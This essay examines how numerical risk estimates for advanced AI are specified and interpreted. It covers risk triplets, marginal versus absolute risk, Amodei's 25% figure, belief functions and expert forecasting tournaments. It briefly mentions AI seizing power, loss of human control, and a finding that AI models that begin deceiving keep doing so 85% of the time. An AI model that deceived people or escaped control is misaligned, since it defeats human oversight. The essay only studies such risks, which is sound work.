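# Rigour in quantitative risk estimates for advanced AI models

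## What a numerical risk estimate for an AI model states

A quantitative risk estimate for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a number or range for the probability or size of a defined harm, or both, over a stated period. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have used similar estimates for half a century. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, set the pattern by splitting a reactor accident into smaller events, giving each one a probability and working out the total. AI developers, forecasters and regulators now make numerical estimates of the risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI, and the European Union's code of practice asks the makers of the most advanced AI models to estimate such risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that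 the field has no consensus on the best current methods.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a post that introduced a public dashboard, gives a 0.47% probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030. The institute, which runs large forecasting studies, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and the forecast covers those with AI as the proximate cause. The estimate is the median of the probabilities that four language models gave on 10 September 2026.

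The estimate depends heavily on the period it covers. On the same day, the same four AI models gave 0.01% for the next twelve months and 12.3% for the years to 2100, more than a thousand times as much. The 0.47% estimate covers every AI system that anyone will run between now and 2030, so a company can't use it alone to decide whether to release one particular AI model. Because it includes future systems, it also depends on how fast the technology advances. When the institute told each forecaster to assume faster progress than it expected (the 75th percentile of its own forecast), the estimate rose by a factor of 1.42.

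### Three questions

The usual engineering definition of risk goes back to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s* (one described chain of events), its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

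R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, fills in one line as an example: a fire or explosion, with a probability of 0.01%, $100,000 of damage, two injuries and some harm to the firm's reputation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the same scheme to AI. The 0.47% estimate looks less detailed by comparison, because it includes a probability and a minimum size of harm but combines an engineered pandemic, a war between automated weapons and a seizure of power by an AI system into one event.

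Many writers shorten the definition to probability times consequence. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. Kaplan and Garrick rightly thought this shorthand misleading. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million, but the larger loss may bankrupt an insurer that could pay the smaller one out of reserves. Expected loss is useful for adding up many scenarios or weighing a safeguard against its cost, but it hides the rare, enormous losses that make people worry about advanced AI.

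### What a complete estimate specifies

An estimate can answer the three questions and still be vague. For AI, it needs six things before two readers can be sure they interpret it the same way.

| What to specify | What the 0.47% estimate gives |
|---|---|
| The harm and its size | Deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause |
| The period | 10 September 2026 to the end of 2030 |
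| The AI system and its safeguards | No particular system; all AI in the world, under whatever safeguards exist |
| The baseline | None |
| The range | For the 2050 version of the question, 1.5% to 7.5% across the four forecasters |
| The source of each input | The judgement of four language models |

The third row refers to an AI system because a bare AI model does little harm by itself. Jackson and colleagues assess the model together with its tools, interfaces and surrounding software, and *CENTRY* likewise treats risk as dependent on the conditions of deployment. For example, the same AI model poses a different risk behind a filter than on a public download site.

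The claim "a 10% risk from this model" is incomplete without a specific harm, such as criminal cyberattacks on hospitals that cause at least $1 billion of damage worldwide. The period matters nearly as much. A 10% chance every year compounds to about 65% over ten years, while a 10% chance over the whole ten years is roughly 1% a year. With the other items added, the claim might read as follows, using invented figures.

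> If the developer releases AI system A through its own interface, with misuse filters on, there is a 10% probability (range 5% to 20%) that criminal cyberattacks on hospitals cause at least $1 billion of damage worldwide in the next twelve months. If the developer withholds A, and attackers keep the tools they have now, the probability is 6% (3% to 12%). Release therefore adds 4 percentage points (2 to 8). The number of attacks comes from incident records, the damage per attack from insurance claims, and the effect of A on the attackers' success from a panel of twelve experts.

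The range for the difference has to be calculated separately, because whatever makes one of the two estimates too high probably makes the other too high as well. The long version may be just as wrong as the short one, but it lets a critic identify specific weaknesses, such as patchy incident records or experts who have never seen attackers use a system like A.

### Absolute and marginal risk

In the rewritten claim, 10% is the absolute risk, which is the chance of the harm with A in the world. The 4 percentage points are the marginal risk, or uplift, which is the amount A adds to a stated baseline. A release decision depends mostly on the marginal risk, while a hospital's emergency plan depends mostly on the absolute risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) expresses a possible limit in marginal terms, as a rule that the likelihood of a given amount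 of AI-enabled cybercrime damage must not increase by more than a set number of percentage points.

The word "points" there indicates an absolute change rather than a relative one. Elsewhere Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts "a 0.01% increase in the risk" that someone acquires a biological weapon. If the risk was 1% before, that could mean a rise to 1.01% or to 1.0001%, and the first increase is a hundred times the second.

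Errors in defining the event can be harder to notice. The event has to be a harm that could also happen without A. If the example had counted only attacks carried out with A's help, the baseline would be zero by definition, and the estimate would include attacks that the same criminals would otherwise have made with another tool.

An estimate of how much risk a model adds also depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. A developer may prefer to compare its new release with what is already on the market, which is reasonable for assessing one release but a poor way to track a trend. If ten successive releases each add half a point of risk over the previous one, every developer can report a small uplift even though the total has risen by five points.

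Nobody estimated the risk of catastrophe in a world without AI, and it can't be found by subtraction. The Forecasting Research Institute also gives a 1.1% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2030. Subtracting the 0.47% for catastrophes proximately caused by AI leaves about 0.6%, which is roughly the chance of a catastrophe with another proximate cause in a world full of AI. The risk in a world without AI might be higher than that, if AI speeds up vaccine development, or lower, if AI makes wars more likely without being their proximate cause.

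### Points, curves, bands and words

A probability for one size of harm is a single point on what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. The hospital analysis could also give 2% for at least $10 billion of damage and 0.1% for at least $100 billion, and the curve is a line through such points. Kaplan and Garrick treat the curve as the risk and consider a single number not enough to express it. They also ask for a family of curves, to show how unsure the analyst is of any one. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution, also describes risk as a probability distribution over outcomes.

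People easily misread short claims taken from a probability distribution. Risk models explicitly link what an AI system can do to harm in the world and estimate that harm. Murray and colleagues want them to support statements of this kind: given a certain benchmark score, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The 90% refers to expected damage, which is an average over all the ways the year might go, and not to the chance that actual damage in a year will exceed $1 billion. If a $100 billion attack happens once in fifty years and nothing else causes damage, expected annual damage is $2 billion, but actual damage is zero in forty-nine of the fifty years.

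Some analysts avoid exact figures. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Murray and colleagues describe, place likelihoods in coarse bands on a scale that spans orders of magnitude, and combine them with severity levels from marginal to globally catastrophic. A band reflects how little the assessor knows, but risks that differ severalfold can fall in the same band. Words such as "small" or "low" are even less precise. Murray and colleagues object that a forecast of a "significant" increase is very hard to refute, whereas a predicted tenfold rise in damage should be visible in yearly loss figures.

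### Capabilities and thresholds

Most of what developers measure is capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score shows how many of them the AI model solved. It does not cover who might attack, who might be harmed or over what period. Kaplan and Garrick draw the relevant distinction between a hazard, which is a source of danger, and a risk. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in the liner Queen Elizabeth.

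The formula that Wisakanto and colleagues use makes the gap explicit:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

A benchmark helps estimate the first factor, the probability that the model has the capability. If a test shows beyond doubt that it does, this factor is 1. If safeguards then hold the chance of misuse to 1%, and one misuse in ten leads to harm, the scenario has a probability of 0.1%. If the developer instead lets anyone download the model and misuse becomes practically certain, the probability rises to about 10%, although the benchmark score is the same. Capability tests are valuable when they show that the first factor is close to zero, because the product is then close to zero too, whatever attackers intend.

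The same distinction applies to the limits that companies set. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity above which a risk counts as unacceptable. Older industries have risk thresholds. US aviation rules allow at most one failure per billion flight hours of the kind that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and the British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Murray and colleagues complain that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds only for capabilities, which are only the source of the risk.

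Koessler and colleagues agree that risk thresholds are better in principle, but in 2024 they judged AI risk estimates too unreliable to decide whether a model should be released. They advised companies to choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This is sensible, but someone still has to judge at what level of ability the risk becomes too high, and without at least a rough estimate of that risk, nobody can explain why a capability threshold is set where it is.

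### Dario Amodei's 25%

One of the best-known numbers in the public debate meets almost none of these requirements. On 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not specify which harm, period or AI system he meant.

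A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute opened its dashboard post with the same figure, writing that Amodei "has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades". The post links to the Axios article for this claim, but the article's quotes from Amodei do not mention extinction or the next few decades.

By "really, really badly", Amodei probably meant every kind of very bad outcome, or he was speaking loosely on a stage. His 25% and 75% add up to 100%, so if he meant extinction, he was giving no chance to a future in which AI kills a billion people, or keeps a dictator in power permanently, and humanity survives. The institute's reading of the phrase as extinction is partly excusable, because Axios explained the question as one about AI destroying humanity, and a reader may assume that Amodei answered the question he was asked.

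Extinction within a few decades is only one of the ways things could go really badly, so Amodei's answer implies that its probability is at most 25%. His answer is consistent with 20% or 1%. The restatement turned this upper limit into an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute then compared that estimate with experts' figures for an AI-related catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, to show that forecasts "vary wildly". They may well, but the comparison doesn't show by how much, because the figures are for different events.

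Other outlets attached the number to different events. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applied it to job losses and security risks in the headline, and to AI "dooming us all" in the article. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean threats to societal systems, misuse and runaway outcomes. According to the summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he reaffirmed 10–25% for the collapse of civilisation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) kept his wording but listed his estimate next to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, as though the two men had estimated the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton has called such figures a wild guess.

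As Amodei's 25% estimate was repeated, the description of the event it referred to was lost. A government that takes the 25% seriously can't tell from it whether to prepare for mass unemployment, a breakdown of public order or human extinction. Nor could anyone work out afterwards whether Amodei had been right. A better-specified estimate avoids this problem but raises harder questions about when it carries any information, what evidence and method it needs, and how it can mislead the people who act on it.

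## Randomness, ignorance and what the probability means

Even if Dario Amodei had specified the event, the period and the AI systems behind his 25%, it would still be unclear what the percentage measured. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain can look back at thousands of similar days. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and philosophers disagree about whether a probability for such an event means anything.

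### Frequency and degree of belief

On one interpretation, a probability is a frequency. The analyst picks a set of past cases, called a reference class, and counts how often the event happened in it. This method gives any event that has never occurred a probability of zero, as it would have done for every accident that was the first of its kind. Some frequentists instead use the frequency in an endless series of imagined repetitions, but nobody can say what would happen if the world developed advanced AI a million times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes Richard von Mises, a strict frequentist, who held that the probability of death of a single person "has no meaning at all for us", and by that standard Amodei's 25% is also meaningless.

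On the other main reading, a probability is a degree of belief, usually measured by a bet. If 25 cents is the price at which someone would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, her probability is 25%. This works for events that have never occurred, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that every p(doom) is a probability of this kind, a fact about the speaker's state of knowledge. Bets on extinction are awkward because no one could collect the winnings. Later versions of the method avoid this problem by using the price a person considers fair, whether or not anyone trades.

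The weakness of this reading is that it permits widely different estimates. The strictest Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, require only that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another and that she revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. One expert can put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both can meet these requirements.

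### A die with three unseen faces

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness and remains even for someone who fully understands the process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and evidence can reduce it.

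Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. The uncertainty about how the die will land is aleatoric, while the uncertainty about what is on the hidden faces is epistemic. He then asks three questions about the next roll.

- How confident can you be, on the evidence, that a star will come up? You know of one starred face in six, so 1/6.
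- How likely is a star? One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so 1/3.
- How plausible is it that a star could come up? Only two faces are certainly blank, so 4/6.

The answers of 1/6 and 4/6 follow from what you have seen. The answer of 1/3 also requires assuming that the hidden faces carry stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. If you instead assumed that each hidden face had an even chance of carrying a star, the answer would be 5/12, or about 42%.

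Lohn thinks cyberattacks are common enough for the methods of randomness to work reasonably well, although there is still plenty of ignorance about attackers' motives and new techniques. He considers ignorance dominant for existential risks from AI. He cites evidence that AI models, once they have started to deceive, continue 85% of the time. This frequency is useful, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people outside a test or how society would respond.

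### Belief, Plausibility and the triplet

Lohn keeps ignorance separate by borrowing from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among the individual outcomes, whereas Dempster-Shafer theory lets the analyst assign part of the total to a group of outcomes without dividing it further. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives the example of a system that has failed because of one of three components. An expert who knows only component A gives it a 0.3 chance of having caused the failure. Standard practice would split the remaining 0.7 into 0.35 for B and 0.35 for C, two precise figures about parts the expert knows nothing about. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the analyst can assign the whole 0.7 to "B or C".

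For a catastrophe there are only two outcomes, and the assessment becomes a triplet [C, N, I] that adds up to 1. C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Two measures follow:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Belief, in this technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die, the values [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] represent the evidence for a star, the evidence against it and ignorance, so the Belief in a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. When ignorance is zero, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

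The approach is most natural when the evidence concerns how reliable a source is. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard. The accusation justifies an 80% Belief in his guilt but not a 20% Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have accused the right man.

### From a triplet back to a probability

Lohn shows that experts with very different levels of ignorance can have the same probability. He computes the probability as C/(C+N), which leaves ignorance out, so an expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and an expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both have a probability of 0.25. The first has no ignorance and a Plausibility of 0.25, and thinks that three quarters of what is known rules catastrophe out. The second has almost no evidence in either direction and a Plausibility of 0.997. Lohn is right that a policymaker would want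 to know which expert gave the estimate.

But the formula itself assumes that the unknown part would divide in the same ratio as the known part, so an expert who knows almost nothing gets her probability from the ratio of two very small amounts of evidence. If she reduced N from 0.003 to 0.001, her probability would double to 0.5. Another common conversion splits the ignorance equally between the outcomes, which gives C + I/2. The two methods agree only when there is no ignorance or the evidence is evenly balanced.

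| Triplet [C, N, I] | C/(C+N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with almost total ignorance [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Lohn's die [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Lohn's sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Lohn's concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The choice of conversion can reverse a ranking. Daniel (2005), in *On Probabilistic Transformations of Belief Functions*, compares two partly hidden maps. One shows 60% water and 15% land, with 25% hidden. The other shows 70% water and 25% land, with 5% hidden. Lohn's formula gives an 80% probability of water at a random point on the first map and 74% on the second. Equal splitting gives 72.5% for both. A third method, which compares the Plausibilities of the two outcomes, gives 68% for the first and 71% for the second.

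The last two rows of the table come from Lohn's example of a forecasting study in which a group of sceptics gave a probability of 0.001 for an existential catastrophe caused by AI and a concerned group gave 0.25, a 250-fold gap. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, and differ only in their evidence against catastrophe and in how much they think they don't know. With equal splitting, the same triplets give 0.25 and 0.50, so the gap shrinks to a factor of two and neither figure matches its group's original estimate.

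His basic point still holds, because other triplets reproduce the stated probabilities under equal splitting. The sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. Belief is still equal and the probabilities still differ 250-fold. But the sceptics, who admit to being half ignorant under Lohn's formula, now claim almost no ignorance. As Lohn acknowledges, an analyst can't tell from the stated probabilities which account of their ignorance is right. He also doubts that the two groups had equal Belief, since the concerned group was swayed by cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one.

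### Combining two experts

Lohn's other calculation combines the estimates of two invented experts, who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Suppose both assign all of the remainder to no catastrophe, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching entries gives their agreement, which is 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.68 against. The other two products, 0.15 × 0.8 and 0.85 × 0.2, add up to a conflict of 0.29.

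Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides what is left by 0.71, so Belief and Plausibility both become 0.042. Yager's rule, which the computer scientist Ron Yager proposed as a correction, counts the conflict as ignorance. The result is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into about 4% because it treats the experts as independent sources. Both think catastrophe is unlikely, so the rule counts their agreement as stronger evidence against it than either estimate alone. If the experts have read the same articles, the second estimate adds little to the first. For such cases, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average, which would give about 17%. AI experts read much the same papers and talk to each other, so 17% looks like a better summary than 4%.

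The result depends even more on what the experts meant by their numbers. If the remaining 85% and 80% stand for ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on what the remaining percentages mean, and surveys seldom include a question about that.

### Two objections to belief functions

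Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when sources conflict. In Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample, which Sentz and Ferson recount, two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

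Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the R package dst, follows a 2005 argument by Rolf Haenni that the surprising result comes from how Zadeh modelled the case. Each doctor gave exactly zero to the other's favourite diagnosis, which ruled it out however strongly the other doctor believed it. If an analyst treats each doctor as only 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the tumour a Belief of about 1% and the other two diagnoses about 47% each. The defence is sound, and the problem isn't peculiar to Dempster-Shafer theory, because multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same absurd certainty. With either method, one overconfident expert can rule out an outcome for the whole panel.

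Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, makes the more basic objection that Belief in a claim amounts to the probability that the evidence proves it, whereas a decision usually depends on the probability that it is true. In his example, Mary has made a ham or turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his Belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees it while the filling is unknown. Learning the filling would raise his Belief to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief would pay to find out the filling, even though knowing it would not change the chance of winning.

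Pearl also found that Dempster's rule can remove ignorance without good reason. In one puzzle, one of three prisoners is guilty. A prisoner asks the jailer to name an innocent one among the other two, and the jailer does. The probability that the prisoner who asked is guilty then depends on how the jailer chooses when both of the others are innocent. Nobody knows how he chooses, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule nevertheless gives exactly 1/2, with no gap between Belief and Plausibility.

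Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence of his abstract, Pearl adds that the available methods for turning that evidence into decisions can't use this richness. A published reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepts Pearl's argument under his assumptions but questions whether those assumptions always apply.

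### The case for a single probability

Bayesians argue that ignorance needs no separate theory, because a probability distribution can represent it. In the die example, if you considered every proportion of starred faces equally likely before looking at any face, then after seeing one star and two blanks you would give the die a 29% chance of having one starred face in total, 34% for two, 26% for three and 11% for four. The chance of rolling a star therefore ranges from 1/6 to 4/6, the same limits as Belief and Plausibility, with an average of 37%.

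The distribution also shows how much there is to learn. If you turn over one more face, the 37% rises to 50% if the face has a star and falls to 28% if it is blank. If every face were already visible, another look would change nothing. Only the average matters for a bet on the next roll, but the spread matters for deciding whether to turn over another face first. Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure that evidence rarely justifies. That is a reasonable objection here, because the 37% depends on the starting assumption, though his own 1/3 also depends on an assumption.

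Bayesians also have an argument for acting on one number. Suppose someone uses her Beliefs about the die as betting prices. She would sell a bet that pays $1 on a star for 17 cents and a bet that pays $1 on a blank for 33 cents. She collects 50 cents and pays out $1 however the die lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one can be made against a person if and only if her prices break the rules of probability. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved, without using bets, that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if she had a single set of probabilities.

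The betting argument assumes that she buys and sells at the same price. If she buys a star bet only at 17 cents or less and sells it only at 67 cents or more, she avoids the sure loss. At prices in between, she declines to trade. This is a problem for using intervals in regulation, because a regulator can't decline to choose and must either let the AI model go on sale or block it.

Suppose a delay that costs $100 million would prevent a possible loss of $1 billion. The delay is worthwhile on expected cost if the probability of the loss is above 10%. Yager's rule gave a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32, so the probability could be on either side of that threshold. A regulator who acts on the worst case would delay, and one who acts only on positive evidence would not. *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* (Strat, 1990) concedes that no theory can prescribe an action here without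 a further assumption. Acting on the worst case would also justify spending up to $997 million to prevent the same loss when the triplet is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which would describe almost any danger that nobody has studied.

The Bayesian case for using a single probability is convincing for making decisions, but it doesn't help choose between 0.1% and 25%, since both are coherent.

### What an analyst should report

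Lohn quotes Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, as writing about risk in general that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" and replaced by uncertainty. Aven thinks some current approaches misguide decision-makers. Uncertainty would replace probability in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet of scenario, probability and damage. A danger would then count as a risk even if nobody could put a defensible number on it, and a probability would be one way of describing the uncertainty. This protects against mistaking "no estimate" for "no risk", but it also makes risks harder to compare.

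In practice, the reports the two sides ask for overlap a good deal. Lohn would still ask for the probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A Bayesian would report the average probability, the distribution around it and the starting assumption. An analyst who followed Aven would describe the uncertainty and the knowledge behind it, and would give a probability only where that knowledge supports one.

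Pearl suggests connecting these by using the triplet to summarise the evidence, then using that evidence to update a starting probability. The update multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two Plausibilities, (C + I)/(N + I). For [0.25, 0.75, 0] the ratio is 1/3, which takes an analyst from 50% to 25%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] it is 0.998, so an analyst who starts at 50% or 1% stays almost exactly there. Evidence this limited can't produce a probability of 25%, or any other, and anyone who reports one should state that it is their starting assumption.

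Lohn's two questions are worth asking for this reason, whatever one thinks of his formula. The answers will also be guesses, as he acknowledges, and experts have had less practice giving them than estimating probabilities. A regulator who must act today may have to treat two estimates of 25% alike, but one who can wait a year and pay for more tests needs to know which estimate the tests could change.

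## Whether expert forecasts of AI catastrophe have an adequate basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) advise governments not to rely on any published probability of human extinction from AI. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't object to companies or researchers using such forecasts. But they argue that before a government restricts what people may do, it needs a justification for the forecast that could convince a sceptic. They think only the frequency of similar events, a theory that yields the probability, or a record of good forecasts could provide one, and they find none of these for AI extinction.

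### The missing reference class

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. It is harder to choose comparable cases for political events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified "superforecasters" (people with unusually good prediction records), pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction caused by AI, writers have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

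Forecasters reply that they can do well without a clear reference class. On Metaculus, a platform that pools predictions, the crowd gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 a 34% chance in mid-December 2021. The forecast had risen to 70% by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was a success for judgement, but the forecasters had many past invasions to draw on and could follow news of troops gathering at the border. Narayanan and Kapoor treat uniqueness as a matter of degree, and human extinction caused by AI is much less like any recorded event than that invasion was.

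Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction reliably. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* uses a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which attacks become rarer at a regular rate as the number of deaths rises. Extending this trend to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But this requires extending the trend over seven orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, beyond the three that the data cover. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate would fall by a factor of 1,000 or more.

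The objection to reference classes is much weaker for smaller harms. Victims reported $10.3 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, so forecasters can start from a trend when they predict next year's losses.

### The missing theory

A forecaster with a good enough theory can estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate the frequency of large impacts that nobody has seen. Attempts to do something similar for AI, such as estimating how much computation a human brain performs, rest on assumptions with far less support and don't address loss of control.

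The asteroid example is incomplete because, as titotal notes, nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether humanity would deflect an approaching asteroid. If policymakers can use the asteroid figure anyway, they might also use a partial theory of AI risk. For instance, they don't need a theory of society to conclude that an AI model can't cause harm through a particular attack if it can't carry out an essential step.

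The asteroid figure, however, clearly means the risk if nobody does anything. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build it, and developers try to make it controllable as part of making it useful. Partial theories can therefore set limits on particular scenarios, but nobody has yet used them to derive a convincing probability of extinction.

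### What forecasters answered

Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to use their judgement, and their judgements differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants also tried to persuade one another, and the organisers paid those who succeeded. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of superforecasters ranged from almost zero to 1%. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the middle half of AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

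Most forecasts since then have been about catastrophe, a broader event than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel of AI experts who answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, and the tournament used nearly the same definition. The last row comes from the four AI models behind the 0.47% estimate, which answered a similar question.

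| Median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

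The expert panel of 2026 gave lower probabilities for 2050 and 2100 than the tournament's experts had given in 2022, although AI had advanced quickly in between. The difference shows that expert forecasts depend heavily on which experts an organiser recruits. It doesn't mean that experts became less worried, because the two groups had different members.

The probabilities in these surveys depend more on the size of the harm than on anything else. The same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. An official might read that experts consider "a major AI harm" more likely than not, and elsewhere that they give "an AI catastrophe" 2%. Both answers come from the same people, and they are compatible because they refer to harms of different sizes.

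The form of the question can affect a forecast more than the choice of experts. In a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. Titotal recounts that the organisers later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to give their answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer became 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. At least one of these medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

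Experts are probably less suggestible than the public, but the tournament's reading material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, and four of them were 5%. titotal also describes a mistake that careful people are prone to. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may think it arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't erupt within 50 years, and so puts the chance of an eruption at 5%. Geologists put it at about 1 in 14,000.

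### Eight weeks of argument

People who disagree this much might converge if they had time to examine each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week attempt at this in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Lohn tried to explain the 250-fold disagreement between these two groups by ignorance. The participants read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

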